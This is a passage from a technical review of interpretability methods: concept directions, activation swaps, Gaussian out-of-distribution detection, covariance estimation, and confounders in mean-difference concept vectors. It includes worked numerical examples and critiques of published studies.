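$$z_A' = z_A + (u^\top z_B - u^\top z_A)\,u .$$

Fabien, a researcher at the AI auditor SaferAI, applies this test to sentence openings such as "but his favorite color is" and "but her favorite color is". If gender lies along $u$, and the rest of the vector is the same for both sentences, the model's output for the edited "his" sentence should match its output for the "her" sentence. Directions from ordinary probes did badly in GPT-J but better in GPT-2.

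The test needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. These are easy to write for gender, but much harder for a concept such as honesty. A direction that contains all the information the network represents about the sentence would also pass, because the test doesn't penalise extra content. Fabien therefore repeats the swap with unrelated concepts, on which a gender direction should have no effect. Success on the sentences tested also doesn't guarantee success on others.

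Makelov and colleagues describe a further problem, in which swapping positions along a direction changes the output as expected even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a latent vector has two coordinates. The first is 0 for A and 2 for B, the second is 0 for both, and the remaining layers compute $h(z) = 5z_2$. The output is 0 for both inputs, and swapping the whole vectors changes nothing. Now swap only the positions along $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which are 0 for A and $\sqrt{2}$ for B. This moves A's vector from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the output rises from 0 to 5. The swap has this effect because $u$ combines the first coordinate, which distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

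Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in real language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A direction found by search appeared to encode the names' positions, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. The researchers don't reject swapping activations along a direction as a test, but they recommend additional evidence about how the network computes its answer. They consider the illusion less likely in the running sum of all the blocks' outputs than inside a single block.

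The plain mean difference is partly protected from this problem because it has no component along a coordinate where the class means are equal. In this example it is $(2, 0)$, and swapping along it correctly has no effect. Directions found by searching for large swap effects don't have this protection. Neither does the discriminant direction, which in the three-coordinate example gave a weight of −4 to a coordinate with equal class means.

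Emneby and colleagues try to reduce the risk by copying only components that a real input has. This doesn't fully remove it, since $\sqrt{2}$ is B's real position along $u$ but neither input has the vector $(1, 1)$. But their swaps do take place in the running sum. They also trained a reference direction on the effects of swaps alone, rather than on prediction. For birth years in Llama-2-7B, this direction was 26 degrees from the penalised probe's direction and 85 degrees from the unpenalised probe's. So the probe's direction was close to the reference only after Emneby and colleagues had chosen the penalty by its effect on swaps.

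### What observational, interventional and counterfactual evidence license

Joshi and colleagues rank causal claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one level isn't enough to support a claim at the next. Observational evidence shows which things occur together. Interventional evidence shows what an edit does, typically on average over a set of prompts. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened differently in a specific past case, such as which change to the latent vector would have made the model refuse a prompt that led to a harmful answer.

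In this scheme, held-out accuracy is observational, while steering, ablation and swaps are interventional. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual level, because calling a component necessary for an answer means that this particular answer would have been different without it. Interventions that change the average output show only that changing the component is sufficient to change that output, not that it is the only component with such an effect.

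A full counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone wants to know what it would have written if its fifth layer had produced the vector for "The Colosseum is in". They would first infer the background factors behind the original run, then substitute the other vector, and finally compute the output with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary swaps perform only the substitution, because they lack a model of how the hidden factors interact.

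Requiring a causal model seems too strict when the claim is only about a vector. With the same weights, prompt and random seed, a network is deterministic, so running it again with the edited vector gives the output it would have produced with that vector. A causal model matters when the claim is about a concept. "If the request had been less polite" doesn't determine which vector to put in, since a less polite request might also be shorter or more urgent.

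An experiment on the right level can still be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a confounder that always changes together with the concept can't be detected until someone finds examples where one changes without the other.

They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half used language that readers could take as a stronger claim than the method supported. This is a rough estimate because language models did the rating, with some human oversight, and because it depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" causally, which the researchers may not have intended.

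### Looking for concepts that must change

The tests so far start from a concept a person has chosen. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (2025), start from the model's behaviour and look for the smallest set of changes that would alter it. Their example is a language model that predicts from a short biography whether a person has a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but for occupations in between it predicts yes more often for men. This gives four behaviour classes: high earners, medium-earning men, medium-earning women, and low earners.

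Let $s$ be a short vector of concepts, here occupation and gender. A concept differentiates class $k$ from class $l$ if replacing its value with the value from class $l$ changes the behaviour from $k$ to $l$ for at least one pair of inputs, and replacing any other single concept does not do so for any pair. For example, occupation differentiates high earners from medium-earning men because changing gender alone never turns one into the other.

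A direction defined by an intervention can differ from a difference of class means. If half of the high earners are women, the mean difference between high earners and medium-earning men includes half a step in gender as well as the step in occupation, while the interventional definition includes only the step in occupation.

Goyal and colleagues train a small network $\tau$ on top of the language model's last layer to compute $s = \tau(z)$, without any labels for gender or occupation. They require that $s$ predict the behaviour class through $p(k \mid s) \propto \exp(w_k^\top s)$. For each pair of classes, training also looks for two examples whose concept vectors differ by a shift with a single nonzero entry,

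$$s_l = s_k + \delta_{kl},$$

and the shifts together must cover every dimension of $s$. They prove that this recovers the true concepts up to order and scale, provided that the behaviour really has this form and that each concept differentiates at least one pair of classes.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers, so that they knew the right concepts in advance. With vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 on a measure of whether each dimension captures only one concept, where 1 is perfect. Training for prediction without the one-entry shifts scored 0.05. In a case study of real refusals, the method produced two dimensions that they interpret as harmfulness and topic, but they had no known answer to check this interpretation against.

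Goyal and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify whether behaviour changes are sparse in this sense. The replacements in their definition also take place in an assumed model of the behaviour, not in the language model itself. The method learns from vectors and behaviour labels, so its evidence is observational, and the causal conclusion follows from the theorem if its assumptions hold. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a related method, noting that a guarantee that the concepts are unique isn't evidence that the network computes with them. Goyal and colleagues leave steering with their concepts to future work.

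### When a readable correlate is enough

People who use mean differences descriptively can accept all of this and reply that they aren't making a causal claim. A barometer helps forecast a storm, even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Someone who monitors prompts for personal data needs a score that is high when personal data are present, whether or not the data influence the model's answer, so they don't need an intervention. A summary of a dataset doesn't need one either, because whether smiling faces lie further along a line than neutral ones doesn't depend on what $h$ does with the line.

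Joshi and colleagues connect this attitude with constructive empiricism, the view that a theory can be acceptable because it predicts observations correctly, even if it isn't a true account of what lies behind them. They also discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They object that success on one task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. They point to probes that lost accuracy when the data changed.

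This is a good argument for testing a monitor on the kind of data it will be used on, and for retesting it when the data or the model changes. It is a weaker argument for interventions, because a probe can predict well on new data and still be useless for steering, as in Emneby and colleagues' small transformer. A direction that the network uses can also stop predicting the user's label on new data.

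The defence holds only while the score is used as a description. If a prompt scores high on a harmfulness direction and the model refuses it, the score may justify sending the prompt to a human reviewer. But one would have to change the prompt's latent vector along that direction and see whether the refusal goes away before telling the reviewer that the model refused because of what the direction measures.

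## Do the Gaussian fit and the low-variance rule find what defines a class?

If a class-conditional Gaussian describes a class well, the class's latent vectors should form a single cloud that is densest at the class mean, with a spread that one covariance matrix captures. This is testable, and it holds roughly for some networks and fails badly for others. The low-variance rule also depends on the assumption that the directions in which the vectors vary least define the class, which can be false even when the classes are exactly Gaussian.

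### Detecting unusual inputs

The Gaussian fit is best known for flagging inputs unlike the training data. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed fitting one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix to a classifier's latent vectors, then scoring a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) cited this work as empirical validation of the Gaussian assumption.

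Later results were less uniform. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then tested it on images of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of these when it used latent vectors from the vision transformer ViT-B16, and 58.2% when it used those from SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

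Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the latent vectors. In high dimensions (SwinV2-B's vectors have 1,024), the squared length of a Gaussian vector usually stays close to its average, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2$, because it is a sum over all the dimensions. SwinV2-B's vectors varied in length far more than this, both within and between classes. After subtracting the class means, Müller and Hein also found more extreme values than expected from a Gaussian along the directions they plotted. ViT-B16 came close to the Gaussian prediction on both checks.

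The shared covariance matrix fitted SwinV2-B poorly too. Müller and Hein compared each class's own variance with the shared one along random directions in the whitened space. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for ViT-B16, so a typical class variance differed from the shared one by about 50% in SwinV2-B and 22% in ViT-B16.

As a result, SwinV2-B's score partly measured length. Short vectors had small distances whether or not they belonged to a class, which helps explain why such detectors often miss plain black or single-coloured images. To correct this, Müller and Hein divide every vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. This reduced SwinV2-B's covariance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*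 (2025) includes detectors using both the original and normalised scores.

The method is therefore still in use, but its success doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian. Normalisation gives the vectors equal length, so they all lie on a sphere and can't be exactly Gaussian with full covariance. It only makes the Gaussian a better approximation.

### Tests of shape

Direct tests of normality have given conflicting results, partly because they test different things. *Igeood* (2022) applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to each coordinate of a DenseNet's latent vectors, class by class. The statistic was close to 1, its value for normal data, in every layer except the last block, where normality sometimes failed. The paper advises caution because each coordinate can look normal even when the joint distribution doesn't.

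In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) fitted five standard distributions to the activations of three convolutional networks on four image datasets. After the first layer, the Gaussian fitted very poorly, and distributions with a long upper tail fitted much better. The tail generally grew longer with depth. Pairs of features were also uncorrelated over their normal range but reached extreme values together, which a covariance matrix can't represent. Removing the largest activations destroyed the networks' accuracy, while removing small ones did little harm.

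However, these histograms appear to pool all classes. A unit that responds strongly to one class in ten has a long-tailed histogram overall, even if its values within every class are Gaussian. The same objection seems to apply to *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021), which rejected normality for Inception-v3 features. The paper's other argument does apply within a class. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A unit that often outputs zero therefore has a spike there that no Gaussian can reproduce.

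*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found normally distributed outputs for only 2 of 1,000 handwritten digits. But each test used 500 samples of the network's output for one image, so it measured the network's uncertainty about that image, not the spread of a class.

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) argues that Mardia's test, a common test of multivariate normality, rejects normality over small, harmless deviations when there are many dimensions and examples. The paper instead plots the classes in two dimensions with t-SNE and checks whether ellipses from the fitted Gaussians match the clusters. The objection to the test is fair, but the paper's own check is weak because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods and not the shape of a cluster. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, collected latent vectors from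 1,697 vision models and report compact clusters whose centres can serve as prototypes. This evidence has a similar limitation because it comes mainly from t-SNE and UMAP projections of a single model.

### Several clusters and empty centres

A class can also consist of several groups, so PCX, the method of *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class. In ImageNet, it found separate groups for brown, white and black hens, and for polar bears on ice and in water.

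PCX fits its Gaussians to relevance vectors instead of latent vectors. A relevance vector lists how much each unit contributed to the class score for a given image, so it also depends on the later layers. In one test, PCX assigned new images to one of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Depending on the network, it was right for 56% to 71% of images with relevance vectors, but only 25% to 42% with latent vectors.

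Using more Gaussians per class described the classes better, improving both this accuracy and the detection of outliers, but it made the centres less stable when the training images changed. It didn't explain the network's decisions much better, since it had no clear effect on a test of faithfulness. The test switches off units in order of their relevance to the nearest prototype and measures how far the class score falls.

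The covariance matrices made little difference to how well PCX detected unrelated images. For networks trained on 200 bird species, PCX's mixtures distinguished birds from unrelated images with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for Lee and colleagues' method on the same layer. Replacing the mixture likelihood with the ordinary distance to the nearest centre still gave 0.97, so most of the gain over Lee and colleagues' method seems to come from the relevance vectors. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an established detector that uses no Gaussians did slightly better than PCX.

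PCX also found that the most characteristic feature of ImageNet's "carton" class was a Chinese watermark across the image. The watermark is common in the class and the network relies on it, but it isn't part of what makes something a carton. So even a good description of what the class members share can include an accidental feature of the dataset.

For some classes the mean isn't a typical member. Kalinin trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. The encoded images of a digit formed a ring, and the ring's centre decoded to a blurred average over all orientations. A Gaussian fitted to a ring has its highest density at the centre, where the class has no members. When one VAE encoded four digits together, their rings were nested, with radii from 0.40 to 2.24. Rings with a common centre have the same mean, so a difference of means can't separate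 them. Kalinin has not tested whether trained networks with more latent dimensions behave the same way.

His mathematical model shows another problem with reading meaning into variance. In it, each class is a single prototype image, which the encoder represents as a Gaussian cloud. Training favours wide clouds, but it penalises overlap and fixes the overall spread. For two well-separated classes, the ratio of their widths approaches the ratio of their frequencies. A class that is a quarter as common as the other gets a cloud about a quarter as wide, although neither class has members that vary.

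Kalinin then lets the images of a class vary along one continuous factor with variance $w^2$. If the classes barely overlap, their packing still sets the total width of the cloud. The factor only determines how the variance divides into signal $c^2$, the spread of the encoded means, and noise $s^2$, the encoder's uncertainty about each image:

$$\frac{c^2}{s^2} = 2A - 1, \qquad A = \frac{w^2}{2\beta\sigma_x^2}.$$

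At $A = 2$, three quarters of the variance is signal. Below $A = 1/2$, the encoded means no longer vary with the factor at all. Anyone applying the low-variance rule would then mistake a property the VAE does not encode for one that all members share. These formulas describe an idealised VAE. When Kalinin trained a real VAE on two digits, the class means moved closer together under stronger regularisation, as predicted, but the measured width of the boundary shrank, whereas the theory predicts that it should grow.

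### More dimensions than examples

These methods require estimating a covariance matrix, and concept datasets are often far too small for that. The FastCAV experiments, for example, use 60 concept images and 60 random images. Subtracting each set's mean leaves 60 vectors that sum to zero, so they span at most 59 dimensions. The pooled within-class covariance of the two sets therefore has rank at most 118.

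ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 dimensions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 100,234 of them. More than 99.8% of the dimensions tie for the lowest variance, and the direction the low-variance rule selects depends on the numerical routine.

Having more examples than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a latent space has 4,000 dimensions, the true variance is 1 in every direction, and there are 16,000 examples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about random matrices, predicts that the estimated eigenvalues will range from about 0.25 to 2.25. The lowest estimated variance would then be about a quarter of the true variance by chance.

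Estimating each coordinate's variance separately avoids the rank problem, since 60 images are enough for a rough estimate. But the smallest of many rough estimates is nearly always too small. If 100,352 independent Gaussian coordinates all had the same true variance, the lowest estimate from 60 images would be about 40% of that variance.

The usual remedy for the missing inverse is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity:

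$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma_W + \alpha\, m I .$$

Here $m$ is the average variance per dimension and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall scale, this shrinkage is the same correction as adding $\lambda I$ to the covariance in the discriminant direction. Every zero eigenvalue becomes $\alpha m$, so the inverse exists, the Mahalanobis distance is finite, and the Gaussian score can be used. But the eigenvalues keep their order and any ties remain, so shrinkage doesn't help in choosing a direction by the low-variance rule.

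Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. ResNet50's 100,352 entries are the values of 2,048 channels at 49 positions in the image. Averaging each channel over the positions leaves 2,048 dimensions, still far more than 118. Principal component analysis can reduce them to a few dozen, but it keeps the directions with the highest variance and so discards the ones the low-variance rule would select.

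This can also lose information about the class. In the three-coordinate example, the first principal component of the pooled data is about $(0.87, 0.48, 0)$. The class means lie 1.35 standard deviations apart along it, compared with 3.33 along the best direction.

Pooling many classes works better when they share a covariance matrix. By pooling, Müller and Hein had over a million training images to estimate one matrix for SwinV2-B. Estimating a separate full matrix for each ImageNet class would have left only about 1,300 images per matrix.

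### What the low-variance rule picks

The rule can fail even when the covariance matrix is known exactly. In the three-coordinate example, both versions of the rule rank the third coordinate first, although the two classes have the same mean on that coordinate.

Members of a class can share a property with everything else in the dataset. For example, if all the red squares and blue circles appear on a white background, the background varies little among the red squares but has nothing to do with being a red square.

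The ratio of within-class to total variance repairs this failure for any direction $u$, not just for single coordinates:

$$r(u) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_W u}{u^\top \Sigma_T u}.$$

A value of 1 means that the class means don't differ along $u$, and a low value means that most of the variance lies between the classes. With two equally common classes, the example gives:

| Direction | Within-class variance | Total variance | Ratio | Separation (standard deviations) |
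|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 3.16 |
| (5, −4, 0)/√41 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 3.33 |

The third coordinate drops from first place to last. The discriminant direction has the lowest ratio, and this holds generally. Since $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$, the ratio equals $1/(1 + J(u))$, where $J$ is Fisher's criterion, so minimising the ratio maximises $J$. The repaired low-variance rule is therefore a form of discriminant analysis.

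If the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of a single class replaces $\Sigma_W$, the ratio can also be low where class $k$ is unusually uniform and the other classes are not, even if all the means agree. This fits Taeb and colleagues' definition, in which a dimension belongs to the core of a class if its distribution differs between classes.

The repaired rule still needs enough data. With 120 latent vectors in 100,352 dimensions, there is almost always a direction along which all members of A land on one point and all members of B on another. The estimated ratio along that direction is zero, which looks like perfect separation. This happens even when the labels are random, so the ratio means little without shrinkage and a check on held-out examples.

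The original rule's dependence on scale matters in practice. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 20 and dividing its outgoing weights by 20 leaves every output unchanged. The same scaling would raise the third coordinate's variance from 0.01 to 4 and move it from first place to last. The ratio wouldn't change, because both variances would grow by the same factor.

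Rotation changes even the ratios of single coordinates. If we replace the first two coordinates with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the within-class variances become 1.8 and 0.2, so they are no longer tied. The ratios become 0.78 and 0.29 instead of 0.50 and 1. The lowest ratio over all directions is still 0.26, so only the search over coordinates depends on the choice of axes.

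Some networks do have preferred axes. Kalinin shows that a VAE whose encoder uses diagonal covariances is penalized for a class boundary at 45 degrees to the axes, so its boundaries tend to line up with them. He warns that alignment doesn't give each axis a meaning of its own, because the VAE may reach a lower loss by putting class identity on an axis that already encodes some continuous variation.

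A ReLU unit that never responds to zebras has zero variance within the zebra class, so the low-variance rule ranks it first. If the unit responds to coffee cups, the single-class ratio also ranks it first, although not looking like a coffee cup does little to define a zebra.

### Ranking directions by their effect

Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, begin with the directions of highest variance. Their method has three steps:

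1. Apply a singular value decomposition to the latent vectors of the whole dataset. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors spread along them.
2. Discard that order and rank the directions by their effect on a class score. For each image, multiply the vector's component along the direction by the gradient of the class score in that direction, then compare the class average with the values for other classes.
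3. Cluster the images with the highest components along the top directions, and use the mean of each cluster as a concept vector.

The last step is necessary because one direction can respond to unrelated things. The top direction for "police van" responded both to the markings on vans and to dogs' chests, and clustering split it in two.

The example shows why the second step matters. The first two principal components are about $(0.87, 0.48, 0)$ and $(0.48, -0.87, 0)$, with total variances of 2.44 and 0.56. Suppose the remaining layers compute $h(z) = 5z_1 - 4z_2$. A step of length one changes the output by 2.4 along the first component and by 5.9 along the second, even though the second has less variance.

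Graziani and colleagues tested their directions on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They removed a concept by zeroing the layer weights that correspond to the largest entries of its vector. Removing five concepts this way lowered accuracy on validation images from 76.2% to 67.6%, while zeroing random weights lowered it to 73.4%. The comparison supports the ranking, but zeroing weights also removes whatever else they carry, so the test is less specific than ablating a single direction.

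They also asked 30 people to find the odd one out among image segments, four of which came from the same concept. The participants succeeded 88% of the time, so the concepts look coherent to people.

High variance alone is a poor guide to concepts. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) applied principal component analysis to VGG16's latent vectors for a varied set of basketball images. The directions were often incoherent, and none corresponded to the ball. They then grouped vectors that could be written as combinations of one another and ran the analysis within each group, which produced separate concepts for shirts, heads, the ball and the gym. The comparison relies on looking at example images, but it suggests that a varied concept may need several dimensions.

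### A Gaussian over probe directions

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fits a Gaussian to a collection of directions instead of a class of latent vectors. The result, called a Gaussian Concept Subspace, is meant to describe a concept in a language model without relying on a single probe, whose direction changes with its training data.

For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" or "town", Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that didn't. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic probe on the model's latent vectors for these texts, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean and variance of each coordinate across the 1,000 probe directions define a Gaussian, from which they sampled new concept vectors, usually within one standard deviation of the mean. They treated the coordinates as independent and kept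 only the variances, which avoids using a full covariance matrix that would have no inverse when estimated from 1,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

This Gaussian describes how much a probe changes when its training examples change, so it is closer to an error bar than to a description of the class. Training each probe on more examples would normally make the Gaussian narrower, even though the concept would be the same.

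In the three models tested, the original probes for a concept typically had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. Vectors sampled within one standard deviation of the mean had similarities above 0.93, as expected for vectors chosen to lie near the centre. The sampled vectors also classified texts about as accurately as the original probes, and sometimes more accurately. However, the comparison favours the sampled vectors. Zhao and colleagues tested each probe on the 8,000 texts left out of its training sample, but tested the sampled vectors on all 10,000, including texts used to train the probes behind the Gaussian.

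Zhao and colleagues tested the methods by asking Llama-2-7B to write angry film reviews while steering it towards joy. GPT-4o rated the reviews for joyfulness and for repetition and chaos, where lower is better. At the best strength for each method, reviews steered with vectors from within one standard deviation scored 2.98 for joyfulness and 4.86 for repetition and chaos. Those steered with a single probe trained on all the examples scored 3.02 and 5.92, and those steered with the mean difference scored 1.80 and 5.44.

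Zhao and colleagues conclude that their vectors balance joy and fluency better and are more robust than the single probe. The ratings only weakly support this. At some lower strengths, the single probe produced more joyful but less fluent text, so neither method was clearly better.

They also tried wider ranges, up to five standard deviations, and each time steered with the average of the sampled vectors. If the samples lie evenly around the mean, that average should be close to the mean for every range. Yet the best joyfulness scores for the five ranges varied from 2.46 to 2.98. Differences of half a point may therefore come from variation in the generated text and its rating, and the gap between the Gaussian's vectors and the single probe is smaller than that.

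## Does the difference of class means isolate one concept?

A mean difference includes every property that is more common in one class than in the other. The calculation doesn't separate the concept of interest from the others, so whether the result isolates one concept depends on which examples are in each class.

Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, one for shape and one for background. The shape coordinate is 0 for images in class A and 2 for images in class B. The background coordinate is 1 if an image contains grass and 0 if it doesn't, and grass appears in 20% of A's images and 80% of B's. The class means are then $(0, 0.2)$ and $(2, 0.8)$, so their difference is $(2, 0.6)$. Someone who calls this axis "shape" and steers with it also adds grass. If grass were equally common in both classes, the difference would be $(2, 0)$.

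The same calculation works for any number of properties, as long as their effects on the latent vector add up. Let $\delta_c$ be the shift caused by the concept, $\delta_j$ the shift caused by property $j$, and $p_{jA}$ and $p_{jB}$ the shares of each class that have property $j$. Then

$$\Delta\mu = \delta_c + \sum_j (p_{jB} - p_{jA})\,\delta_j .$$

A slight imbalance can matter if the property changes the latent vector a lot, and many slight imbalances can add up. Suppose half of all images have some property, and a researcher draws 60 images for each class at random. The shares of images with the property in the two classes will typically differ by about 0.09 by chance. Fifty independent properties of this kind, each shifting the latent vector by a length of 1 in its own perpendicular direction, together add a vector of length about 0.65 to the difference of means. Drawing more images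 reduces this chance part but not the 0.6 in the grass example, because that imbalance is in the population the images come from.

Correcting for within-class covariance doesn't help either. If shape has variance 1 within each class and the background coordinate has variance 0.2 (0.16 from the presence or absence of grass and 0.04 from noise), the discriminant direction is $(2, 3)$, which puts more weight on grass than on shape. The correction removes variation unrelated to the class label, but grass is a fairly reliable clue to the label.

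### Balancing the examples

In 2016, Tom White found that a "smile" vector for a generative model of faces was mixed with gender, so adding it changed gendered features as well as the mouth. He corrected the vector by balancing the examples so that smiling and unsmiling faces had the same share of men and women. The same problem appears in the later GdVAE, where the mean of the "smiling" class decoded to a woman's face.

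In the grass example, a researcher can balance the classes by averaging the images with and without grass separately within each class, then giving the two averages equal weight. A's mean becomes $(0, 0.5)$ and B's becomes $(2, 0.5)$, so grass cancels out of the difference. The resulting direction is noisier, however. With 100 images per class, the rarer group has only 20, and giving it more weight raises the variance of each class mean by 56%. Discarding images until all four groups have 20 raises it by 150%.

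Balancing removes only labelled attributes. It also gets harder with each added attribute, because ten yes-or-no attributes divide each class into 1,024 groups, many of them probably empty. If every image of B shows grass, there are no images of B without grass to give more weight to. Balancing also can't separate a concept from its own consequences. Smiling raises the cheeks, so a set of smiling faces with unraised cheeks would be unusual.

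### Why making two axes perpendicular isn't enough

In an experiment with a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, a vector meant to make shoes taller also made the pictures brighter. Computing a second vector for brightness and removing that component from the first didn't separate height from brightness.

The grass example shows one way this can happen. If the researcher also computes the background axis as a difference of means, that axis mixes in a good deal of shape, because 80% of the images with grass belong to B, compared with 20% of those without. The background axis is then $(1.2, 1)$. Removing the component of $(2, 0.6)$ along this axis leaves $(0.52, -0.63)$. The two axes are now perpendicular, but moving along the "shape" axis removes more grass than it adds shape.

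The right amount to subtract depends on how often the two properties occur together, not on the angle between the axes. Here it is 0.6 times the background axis, because the share of images with grass differs by 0.6 between the classes. Subtracting this gives $(2, 0.6) - 0.6\,(1.2, 1) = (1.28, 0)$, which lies along the shape axis.

The shoes' height and brightness axes may overlap for a simpler reason. The pictures have black backgrounds, so a taller shoe covers more of the black and makes the whole picture brighter. If this is the cause, even perfectly estimated axes would overlap.

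### Matched pairs

A researcher who can edit the inputs doesn't need to balance attributes one at a time. For each input $x_i$, one makes a copy $x_i'$ that differs only in the concept, and averages the differences between their latent vectors:

$$\Delta_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g(x_i') - g(x_i)\big).$$

The difference of means can also be taken over pairs, each made up of an input and an edited copy. Anything the edit leaves unchanged is then the same in both sets, including attributes nobody thought to label. Pairing also reduces noise in the estimate. If the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9 along some direction, ten pairs estimate the mean difference in that direction as precisely as 100 unpaired inputs per class.

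The difference of means still includes anything the edit always changes along with the concept. Software that adds a smile to a photograph may leave a faint blur around every mouth, and the blur then becomes part of the smile axis. Replacing "his" with "her" in a sentence changes the word as well as the gender. Pasting a timestamp onto an image is about as clean as an edit can be, which is why planted artefacts make good test cases, but nobody can add old age or honesty to an input that cleanly. Editing wouldn't solve the problem with the shoes either, because making a shoe taller also makes it cover more of the black background.

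### Finding the confounder within one class

Sometimes the confounder is the property of interest. An engineer who knows that a skin cancer classifier relies on timestamps may want to isolate the timestamp direction to remove it. Comparing all images with timestamps to all images without them would repeat the mistake made with the background axis above. If most timestamps are on melanomas, the resulting direction also includes melanoma.

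*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) therefore computes the direction from a single class. Within class B, the average latent vectors with and without grass are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$, so their difference is $(0, 1)$. This assumes that members of one class have similar class-defining features whether or not the confounder is present.

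One of the methods they test, P-ClArC, inserts a projection into the network. With $v$ the unit vector of the confounder and $\bar z_{\text{clean}}$ the average latent vector of images without it, every latent vector becomes

$$z' = (I - vv^\top)\,z + vv^\top \bar z_{\text{clean}} .$$

This is ablation, except that the component along $v$ is set to the value typical of clean images instead of zero. A poor direction weakens other features and only partly removes the unwanted one. For example, projecting out the mixed axis $(1.2, 1)$ would shorten a pure difference in shape by 36% and still leave 77% of the length of the shift caused by grass. A second method, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes along $v$.

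Delzer and Bender tested these methods under conditions they consider realistic for medicine, where data are scarce and the confounder almost always occurs with the class. Four of their five image collections had 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, 98% of the images in one class and 2% in the other had the confounder, so each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The confounders included a watermark on photographs of faces and the colour cast of tissue slides from two hospitals.

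Methods that use explanations of the network, including the two ClArC methods, generally did better than the alternatives. CFKD, which doesn't need a concept axis, was the most consistent. It edits images until the classifier changes its prediction, has a teacher identify the edits that changed only the confounder, and adds those images to the training data under their original class. In the experiments, another classifier known to be unbiased could replace the human teacher.

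Many of the methods depend on labels that mark which images have the confounder. When Delzer and Bender got these labels by clustering heatmaps of the network's decisions, the clustering worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance. They also found that choosing between settings is unreliable when the validation set has very few minority images, since accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

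Pahde and colleagues reduce the labelling work in their study of medical images by starting from a small set of known cases. They fit a direction, rank the unlabelled images by their projection on it, have people check the highest-scoring ones, and refit. This can correct wrong labels, but if the first direction includes melanoma, unmarked melanomas will also rank near the top.

Taking the difference of means within one class removes the features that define the class, but not other features that correlate with the concept. If dermatologists draw skin markings mainly around larger melanomas, the marking direction will include size, even though every image shows a melanoma. The method also needs at least one class that contains images both with and without the confounder. No such class exists when the confounder and the class coincide completely, but CFKD can still create the missing images.

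Even a direction estimated from ideal examples may be inseparable from information the task requires. Pahde and colleagues note that the colour patterns of a lesion can be entangled with skin tone in a network's latent space. Removing the direction for skin tone would then also remove some information about the lesion's colour.

### High accuracy without the concept

Researchers often check a concept axis by measuring how accurately it classifies new examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that an axis can pass this check without any examples of the concept. They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, horses and buildings. Each probe used 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

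For each object, they trained an ordinary probe, then ran it on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it. For "horse", these might be empty meadows. They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary images without the object. When tested on detecting the object itself, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

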